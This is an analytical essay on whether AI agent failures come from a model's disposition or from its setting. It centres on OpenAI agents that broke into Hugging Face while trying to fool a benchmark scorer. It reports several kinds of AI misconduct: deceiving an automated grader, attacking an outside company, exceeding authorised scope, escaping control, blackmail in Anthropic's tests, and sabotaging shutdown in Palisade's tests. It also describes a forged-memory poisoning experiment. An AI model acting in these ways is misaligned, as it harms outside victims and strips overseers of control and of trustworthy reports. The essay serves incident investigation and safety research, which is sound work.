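OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They took no payment, read unredacted transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. This was unusually good access, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in another setting. Those questions would best distinguish behaviour caused by the agents' dispositions from behaviour caused by their circumstances.

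OpenAI reasonably added a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour, and the answer was yes. But an inquiry that covers the benchmark and excludes the training will tend to find causes in the benchmark. OpenAI partly made up for this by publishing its own findings on training, which Wijk and colleagues didn't see before publication and had no mandate to check.

The investigators couldn't query the prototype either. OpenAI had put it in restricted storage and said that its own researchers couldn't use it. The precaution was reasonable, but it ruled out the kind of controlled reruns that had changed Anthropic's mind. OpenAI still has the model in storage, so somebody could do those reruns later under tighter security.

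The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They had little choice, since many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. They warned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents' conduct look more reasonable than it was.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers for any task and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's account, which had described agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. The agents wrongly expected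 the scorer to examine how they had obtained each answer, and could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents had only wanted answers to impossible tasks, a better benchmark might have been enough. But a willingness to deceive whoever checks the work could appear in any job with an automated check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published its exact prompt, which outsiders would need to judge how much the wording contributed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the prompt clearly limited agents to the specified weakness. Confusion is therefore a weaker excuse here than in Anthropic's tests, whose instructions wrongly ruled out internet access.

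### A human decision or a misaligned model

Some observers have rejected any explanation centred on the models. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

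He is right that people made the decisions that mattered most in the short term. They switched off the filters, connected the agents to a shared service and let the run continue on 27 June. Calling an attack the work of a rogue AI can make those people look like bystanders, an error Nissenbaum called blaming the computer.

But the argument also depends on the model's disposition, because removing safeguards is dangerous only if the model will do something harmful without them. The complaint says that OpenAI's models don't behave predictably and can often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. That behaviour would have made the attack foreseeable. The lawsuit therefore relies on the model's behaviour to show that OpenAI was careless, while rejecting the idea that this behaviour excuses the company.

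Others put misalignment first. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On this reading, an agent that knowingly attacks an outside company to pass a test is alarming even if better containment would have stopped it, because developers are making agents more capable and will eventually give them more freedom. The two readings differ mainly in the remedy they suggest. A court can much more easily order a company to improve its monitoring than to produce a better-behaved model.

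OpenAI's August report emphasised how unusual the circumstances were, but in response to the lawsuit, a spokesperson said that the state was singling the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". These positions are in tension. They are compatible if the disposition is common and this particular trigger was rare, but then the trigger's rarity offers little reassurance. The spokesperson's answer also encourages people to blame AI developers as a group, which would give customers no reason to prefer the developer that does most to fix the problem.

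### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI acted against the prototype before it had finished explaining the model's behavior. It reported that it had shut down the model's family by 23 July, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. When its report appeared in August, OpenAI was still holding back some work, including the release of its next flagship, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

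OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. After the escape on 20 September, it announced a much wider pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Eight days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

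A developer can select against a disposition far faster than a market can. In the earlier two-model example, customers with perfect information took 72 periods to cut the riskier model's share from a half to a tenth. A developer that withholds a model cuts its share to zero at once. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before public release, after its own tests found that the model tended to exceed its scope.

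The prototype is a weaker example because OpenAI had never planned to sell it and lost little revenue by removing it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack and was still on sale in late August. OpenAI removed the prototype altogether, but for Sol it relied on the safeguards in its products, a remedy that focuses on circumstance. Fewer Sol agents took part in the attack, which may justify the difference, but that number also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched from each model. It would be fairer to compare how often each model's agents joined the board when given the same tasks and working time.

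OpenAI also made these decisions under heavy outside pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report but gave no date. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tests, because another incident would have been ruinous, or for both reasons.

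### If Hugging Face had kept quiet

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI, which had launched the agents responsible, thought it might be one of the victims. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on the company's systems, but OpenAI says it saw no connection to Hugging Face at that point. It soon stopped the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which suggested that both firms were investigating the same attack. According to the California Attorney General's less favourable account, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when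 Hugging Face told it about the attack.

If OpenAI's chronology is accurate, the company would probably have stopped the tests and discovered the break-in without the public announcement. Its own alert led it to the credentials, and a private conversation could have confirmed the rest. It is much less clear that the public would have heard about the break-in, or that OpenAI would have searched its training records for a disposition.

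The closest comparison to the July intrusion is from 26 May, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. Nobody announced an attack, and OpenAI's report describes no action against the models then. A weaker response was reasonable because the intrusion was far less serious than July's. Still, staff who saw agents going online in May had a sign of the same disposition, which became a public concern only once there was a victim outside the company.

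Disclosure also prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own models' breaches. If the next victim stays silent, legal duties to disclose may not bring the breach to light. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, observed that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

California claims that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court had tested the claim when the state sued. If the claim is right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, so the injunction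 would probably affect OpenAI far more.

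## Tests that separate a model from its setting

A controlled rerun can show whether a failure would still have happened with another model, other instructions or other tools. Anthropic used this method to investigate its own models, and a company can also use it routinely.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe such a procedure for customer-service agents at a food-delivery company. When reviewers confirm that a conversation went wrong, the company wants to know whether to retrain the model or repair something else. Where feasible, it replays the conversation while separately varying the model, the written instructions, and the tools or scaffold. In outline, a full test has five steps:

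1. Restore the exact input from the logs, including the earlier messages, the instructions and the state of the tools.
2. Run the original model repeatedly with new random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices a model makes when it picks words, so reusing the old seed may recreate the original run, while new seeds show how often it fails.
3. Change one factor and repeat the same number of runs.
4. Restore that factor, change the next one, and compare the failure rates.
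5. Record every factor that made a difference, or "unknown" if none did.

The company allows the labels "multi-cause" and "unknown". Without them, an investigator would have to choose a single cause even when the evidence supported two or none.

Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. Suppose an agent finds two passwords, either of which lets it delete a database. Removing either one alone leaves the failure rate unchanged, so neither seems to matter, but removing both prevents the deletion. Investigators should try combinations of changes before they record the cause as unknown.

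Some rules that make sense for a business handling refunds would mislead a safety investigator. Jiang and colleagues send a case for tool repair if the earliest fault in the conversation lies in a tool, even when the model made mistakes later, because it was then working from corrupted information. But OpenAI's agents went out of bounds when files were missing or tools were broken, and following this rule would have fixed the tools without addressing the agents' tendency to go out of bounds.

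A high failure rate in the reruns is not enough to implicate the model, since other models might fail just as often in the same setting.

### When a failure does not recur

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a failure developers can't reproduce might come from a defect, an unlucky random choice, the environment, or a mixture of these. People often conclude that it was bad luck. If reruns produce no failures, how strongly they support that conclusion depends on the failure rate people are trying to rule out.

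If a model fails with probability p in a given situation, the probability of at least one failure in n independent reruns is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate in this situation | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 300,000 |

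The values in the last column are about 3/p, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of reruns. The same equation gives the rule of three, which states that if n reruns produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand reruns without a failure therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3%, but they can't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is 30 times lower.

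Failing to reproduce a failure is good evidence against a disposition that causes it often, but almost no evidence against one that causes it rarely. Suppose an investigator thinks a failure is equally likely to have been a fluke the model would practically never repeat or the result of a disposition that causes it once in 10,000 runs. After 1,000 clean reruns, the probability of the disposition falls only from 50% to 47.5%. If the suspected rate had been 1 in 100, the same reruns would have almost ruled the disposition out.

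Yet a weak disposition can still harm many people in a product as widely used as ChatGPT.

Comparing two models takes even more runs. If one fails once in 1,000 runs and the other once in 10,000, the expected gap reaches two standard errors only after about 5,400 runs of each. If both failures were ten times rarer, the comparison would take about ten times as many runs.

All of these calculations assume that the investigators have restored the right situation. If the agent had read a web page that has since changed, or a memory entry that nobody saved, the reruns may lack the trigger. The failure rate could then be zero however strong the agent's disposition to fail, and more reruns wouldn't help. Huo and colleagues note that to reproduce a failure, developers must control, replay or at least log the random elements of a run, and that current testing software gives them little help in doing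 so.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment, which could help developers learn about a rare failure before it happens to a customer. A prompt that a model answers safely once may have a small probability, p, of producing a harmful answer another time. The method is to estimate p for each prompt in a test set and look at the prompts with the highest values.

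The p of the riskiest prompt rises as the number of prompts grows, and each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by a roughly constant factor. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000,000 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 1 in 100,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. Applying that factor twice more gives 8.0 for 100,000 prompts, or a p of about 1 in 3,000. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

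Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They also generated 100,000 system prompts and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how many system prompts would lead it to choose the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of about 11. These forecasts are imprecise, but a warning that a failure will occur somewhere between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 deployments is more useful than a test of 100 deployments that finds no failures.

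The method assumes that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts, which Jones and colleagues did not check. Operators often use models in ways that developers didn't anticipate, and several of the failures described earlier arose in such settings. A model may also act differently with real tools than its answers to multiple-choice questions suggest.

An investigator with a known incident needs the failure rate in that particular situation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimating the probability of a single rare failure from forecasting when such failures will emerge. Several recent methods estimate that probability with importance sampling. Researchers alter the model so that it fails often, then count each failure as a fraction that corrects for the alteration. If the altered model fails in half of 500 samples, and each harmful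 answer is 5,000 times as likely as in the original model, the 250 failures together count as 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives a rate of 1 in 10,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of about that size from just 500 samples. Plain repetition would have less than a 5% chance of producing even one failure in that many attempts. The main danger is that the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure common among the original's failures, the estimate can become highly unstable or collapse.

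Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by sampling only from the original model. They periodically stop, check which unfinished answers look most likely to end in the failure, and devote more of their samples to those. *PosteriorBench* (2026) instead tested methods for training a model to produce realistic examples of another model's rare misbehaviour. No earlier training method beat simply sampling until enough real examples turned up and then training on them.

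The measured failure rates depend on the setting as well as the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use excessive computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts. Customers can therefore learn very little from a single published failure rate if the developer doesn't describe the prompts behind it.

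### Blackmail in a fictional company

Laboratory tests can create the triggering situation, which removes the problem of rarity but invites the objection that the researchers caused the behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, June 2025) led to the best-known dispute of this kind. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

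Critics said the scenario was contrived. The emails presented a threat, a secret and a deadline together, and the researchers had made gentler options unlikely to work. A model might have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

The following month, researchers at the UK's AISI published a broader criticism of work on AI scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory to test. At the end of one project, its leader, Herbert Terrace, reviewed film of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of the animal's signs copied what his teacher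 had just signed. The setting largely explained an ability that Terrace had at first credited to the chimpanzee. Summerfield and colleagues wanted proper control conditions and more careful language in scheming research. They did not argue that scheming was impossible or that nobody should study it.

*Agentic Misalignment* meets part of that standard. Its researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the model's goals conflicted with the company's. When neither applied, the models hardly ever misbehaved, so the situation was a contributing cause. But different models given the same emails blackmailed at very different rates, so the situation alone didn't determine the result. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

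Before Claude Opus 4 acted, the researchers also had it consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If the model had been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test. However, this is only a correlation between what the model wrote and what it did, and Anthropic's later reruns of Mythos 5 showed how misleading a model's statements about whether a situation is real can be.

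The formula used for OpenAI's agents gives the failure rate as c × d, where c is the chance that the triggering conditions arise and d is the chance of misbehaviour once they exist. Most of the complaint about contrivance concerns c. An experiment that creates the conditions in every run estimates d but not c. A contrived set-up can also distort the estimate of d if the model reacts to the artificial details and would behave differently in a real company. The 96% figure is therefore good evidence that Opus 4 could blackmail people under pressure, but it is no evidence of how often the model would do so in real workplaces.

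Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. Since the training had changed but the emails had not, this supports the view that the earlier models' dispositions contributed to the blackmail. However, the scenario was famous by then, and newer models are better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some of their scenarios. Good behaviour on a well-known test therefore needs to be confirmed with unfamiliar tests.

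### Resistance to shutdown

In the other dispute, someone reran the experiment with different instructions. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in seven of 100. Many people took these results as evidence of self-preservation.

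Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was concerned with completing the task. They then stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. The same change also stopped it in o3.

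This test was well chosen because the two explanations predicted different results. If self-preservation caused the resistance, the model should have resisted a clear instruction as well as an ambiguous one. The test also shows how people can blame a model for the effects of badly written instructions. By the rule of three, however, even 100 runs without resistance would be consistent with a resistance rate of up to 3%.

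Palisade responded with a much larger set of reruns. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The clarity of the instruction made a large difference, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found. But some models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in up to 97% of runs. The models also obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, which is odd because operators rely on the system prompt to set limits.

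The ambiguity therefore explains much of the original result for some models and little of it for others. The larger study doesn't establish self-preservation either, since excessive persistence at a task would produce the same behavior. An agent that ignores the off switch is a problem for its operator in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A developer worried about self-preservation would concentrate on how a model responds to threats against itself, while one worried about excessive persistence would train it to leave tasks unfinished.

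### Finding the cause from logs alone

Reruns take a lot of compute, and often an investigator has only the log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can find the cause of a failure by reading its log. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

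The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. The experts also found the task hard. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers until they discussed them. They didn't rerun the systems to check what a correction would have done, so the benchmark's correct answers are opinions the experts agreed on.

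Automated methods have improved considerably since then. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace how an error spread. The table compares their results using GLM-5.2, the language model that worked best, with those of the simplest 2025 method on the same model. Who&When is the 2025 benchmark, and Who&When Pro is a newer one whose creators insert errors deliberately, so they know the right answer.

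| Method and benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once, Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Deng and colleagues' method, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Reading the whole log at once, Who&When Pro | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Deng and colleagues' method, Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the older benchmark, using the newer language model by itself affected how well the step with the mistake was found only slightly, so most of that gain came from Deng and colleagues' method. The method is much better at locating a mistake than at classifying it. Even on the newer benchmark, it identified the type of error in at most 41% of cases.

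These scores are weaker evidence about whether a model is at fault than they appear. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues generated automatically, every agent ran on GPT-4o. Knowing that the web-browsing agent made the mistake doesn't show whether the cause was GPT-4o, the agent's instructions or its tool.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by attributing failures to the model, the scaffold, the environment or the grader, the program that marks the agent's work. Its benchmark has 50 failures, with a median record length of 286,000 tokens, compared with 2,400 for the part of Who&When the paper used. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on a measure that balances missed causes against false ones, where 1 is perfect. Asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but repeatedly telling it to challenge its answer and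 look for evidence it hadn't read raised the score to 0.608.

Language models tended to settle early on a plausible explanation and leave later evidence unread. Shaklee and Fischhoff observed a similar habit in people, who stopped looking once they had a sufficient cause. On the two benchmarks with short logs, pressing the model to continue made the results worse, because it had already read nearly everything and often switched to a wrong answer. Someone who uses a language model to investigate an incident should therefore make it keep reading until it has read all the evidence, and not press it further after that.

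Raj and colleagues' best result still includes many mistakes, and their logs are short compared with those from the attack on Hugging Face, where single transcripts ran to millions of tokens. For now, an attribution based only on a log is best treated as a hypothesis to test with reruns.

### Poisoned memory mistaken for misalignment

Sometimes the model acted correctly on the information it was given. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, built a financial reporting system of three agents that shared a store of company documents. They added a forged compliance policy that called for customers' identification numbers in reports that shouldn't contain them. The agents found the policy, usually cited it in their reasoning, and included the numbers. Anyone who saw only the finished report might have concluded that the model was ignoring privacy rules.

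Ahad and colleagues applied the three log-reading methods from the Who&When study to 64 of these failures, all caused by the forged document. One method attributed every failure to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third classified all 64 as ambiguous. They write in their abstract that "the attribution system confidently blamed the model" in all 64, but this is true of only one method.

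A form of controlled rerun did far better. The researchers removed documents from the store one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the system after each removal. They treated the first document whose removal stopped the violation as the suspect. This method identified the forged policy in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 cases without an attack.

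Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no examination of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, because both could generate identical logs. The proof holds if investigators look only at how the model behaves with the forged document in place. In practice, they can also check where the policy came from, and in 59 of 65 cases the agent cited the policy as its authority in its reasoning. The log-reading methods failed partly because the document looked legitimate, and checking who uploaded it might have shown that it was forged.

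The choice of model still made some difference. The forged policy raised the rate of violations by 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's openly available model, and by 51 points with Mistral-7B. Switching from gpt-oss-20b to Mistral-7B would have avoided about a quarter of the extra violations, while deleting the document would have avoided all of them. The less affected model isn't clearly better, because agents are supposed to follow company policy and training them to distrust it could cause other failures. The operator should deal with the document store first, because a developer that only retrained its model would leave the forged policy in place for the next one.

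The experiment used fairly small models and forgeries written to look harmless, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in real companies. But it gives reason not to blame the model by default. The same caution applies to graders and other checking software. Jiang and colleagues discard a complaint against the model if the judgment behind it lacks support, and they don't count a timeout or a lost file as evidence about the model.

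### The records a rerun needs

None of these tests is possible without good records. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need to reconstruct an incident:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Complete prompts, outside information, reasoning and actions | Restoring the situation at a chosen moment |
| Exact version of the model and the scaffold | Testing the system that failed and not its successor |
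| Temperature (how freely the model varies its wording) and random seeds | Recreating the original run, then measuring how often it fails |
| The state of each tool before, during and after | Giving the agent the same files, permissions and error messages |
| A log of recent changes | Identifying the factors to vary first |

Some of this is sensitive, so they suggest putting an edited version in the incident report while the developer keeps the full record for investigators who ask for it. They also suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. A short period can seriously hinder an investigation. Anthropic came across its January 2026 incident more than six months later, by which time a 30-day limit would have erased the transcript.

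Investigators may also need access to the model itself, in the same version and software environment. Developers regularly withdraw old models, and a preserved log is of limited use if nobody can run the model that produced it. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators work at the developer's premises or through a special connection that lets them inspect the model's internals.

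Public databases hold very little information about how an agent was configured when an incident occurred. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare incidents by the approvals an agent needed, whether it ran in the background and how widely it could act. The reports recorded these details too inconsistently, so the researchers could only sort the incidents into low and high autonomy. An investigator relying on the same reports couldn't tell which configuration to restore.

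### Reporting before the cause is known

Neither of the main laws on advanced models lets developers wait to report an incident until everyone agrees on its cause, although both leave some room for this. If developers could wait for agreement, they could delay reporting by continuing to argue.

The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay". These include incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice, which the EU completed in July 2025, gives companies that sign it two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion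 that the model contributed is enough.

Companies can give the cause later, but they must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code calls for a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. This partly addresses Ezell and colleagues' complaint about the draft code. But the code doesn't require a rerun with another model, so a company could describe the chain of events accurately without finding out whether a competitor's model would have done the same.

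California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, so it doesn't have to identify a cause.

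Under the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer has to judge what caused an event before deciding whether to report it. One category is loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. Another is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that sincerely attributes an event to a wrong setting may conclude that it never lost control of the model and so has nothing to report. The EU's test of involvement is better in this respect, because a model can be involved in an incident whoever was at fault.

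The thresholds also exclude many of the failures discussed so far. The deletion at PocketOS injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that can count as a catastrophe in California. The attack on Hugging Face also injured nobody. Its status under SB 53 could depend on whether the agents' attempts to fool an automated scorer counted as deceiving OpenAI about its controls, which OpenAI would have been the first to decide.

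Customers would learn little from the reports in any case. California keeps them out of public records and plans to publish only anonymous, combined annual summaries, beginning in 2027. This protects trade secrets and may encourage developers to be frank with the state. But if a summary gives only the number of incidents and doesn't name the models, readers can blame only the industry as a whole.

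## How the public, customers and investors respond

Accurate blame changes which models people use only if somebody acts on it. In the selection model, c measures how strongly customers react to each failure they attribute to a model. If c is close to zero, whether they attribute one failure in ten or all of them hardly affects which models they use. Most of the evidence on c is indirect. Psychologists have often asked people whom they blame for a failure, and sometimes whether they would still use a similar system, but there is much less research on what customers and investors do after a real failure.

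### Drivers and their automated cars

In the best-known experiments, by Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020), participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control. One drives, and the other monitors and can step in. Participants rated how much each was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, using 100-point scales.

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed whichever one had erred. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants in the relevant conditions. Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was supervising it. A fully automated car that failed to swerve received a blame score of 76, compared with 60 for a car that made the same error under human supervision.

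The gap between human and machine shrank in later studies. It was 11 points when 375 participants read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and 2.6 points when Awad and colleagues repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Those respondents gave both drivers scores in the high 60s. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for Awad and colleagues' warning that juries would be biased towards absolving carmakers. The jury in *Benavides* put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and still ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The national survey didn't include a fully automated car, so it can't show whether human supervision still took 16 points off the machine's score. That reduction matters more for the attribution share than the gap between the two drivers.

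Other experiments found the opposite. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than humans. The results need not conflict, because people may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and more leniently when there is also a human to blame.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* comes closest to measuring Elish's moral crumple zone. Its participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Explaining to the public that supervision is difficult may therefore shift little blame to the manufacturer.

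### Users, developers and agents

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments of their own on AI agents, with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the hacking, and in one version they described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an agentic tool that carried them out. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

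| Version of the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and specifies hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second row, with the AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 for the language model, 79 for the tool |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the harmful means. This is a sensible rule, but in real incidents that information is often missing or disputed. In its rebuttal about Kiro, for example, Amazon didn't say whether the engineer had approved the deletion, which is roughly the difference between the first two rows. Participants learned who had chosen the means from the story, so the experiment shows how people assign blame once they know what happened. It doesn't test how well they work out what happened.

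The last row suggests that people can blame the scaffold for a choice the model made. The language model planned the hacking and directed the tool at each step, yet participants blamed the tool more, probably because it was closer to the harm. Splitting the system into a model and a tool also nearly halved the blame on the user, even though participants rated each party separately and the scores didn't have to add up to 100. A long supply chain may therefore protect both the user and the model from blame.

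People also expected more of humans than of machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack the banks, the person's blame score was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

Another experiment included the company that had developed the AI. This lowered participants' ratings of the user, particularly when the user had made an innocent request, but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Naming the developer thus seems to reduce the blame placed on the user without clearing the AI. The developer's rating was about the same whether it had skipped its safety tests or had run them and ignored a warning. The two stories also differed in what the user asked for, which may have affected the ratings, but the comparison gives no sign that a developer can escape blame by skipping tests.

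### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Courts can't order an AI system to pay damages, so jurors who blame one have to reassign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 American mock jurors would reassign it. Each juror read two of four stories and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

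Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 36% put some fault on the AI at least once. They blamed it most often when the company had contributed to the harm. In one of these stories, an AI system deleted business data. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Jurors who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they used were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI, so blaming it doesn't seem to depend on thinking that AI has a mind.

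Whether the blame then moved unfairly depends on the baseline. Three jurors initially divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in exactly the same way, but changed it differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror 1, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror 2, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror 3, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

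The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company that deployed it. The second kept the other three in proportion. If a party had s% of the fault and the AI had a%, its new share under this method is:

100s/(100 − a)

For the company, that is 40/85, or about 47%. The third juror assigned more blame to the victim and user, and less to the company, than before.

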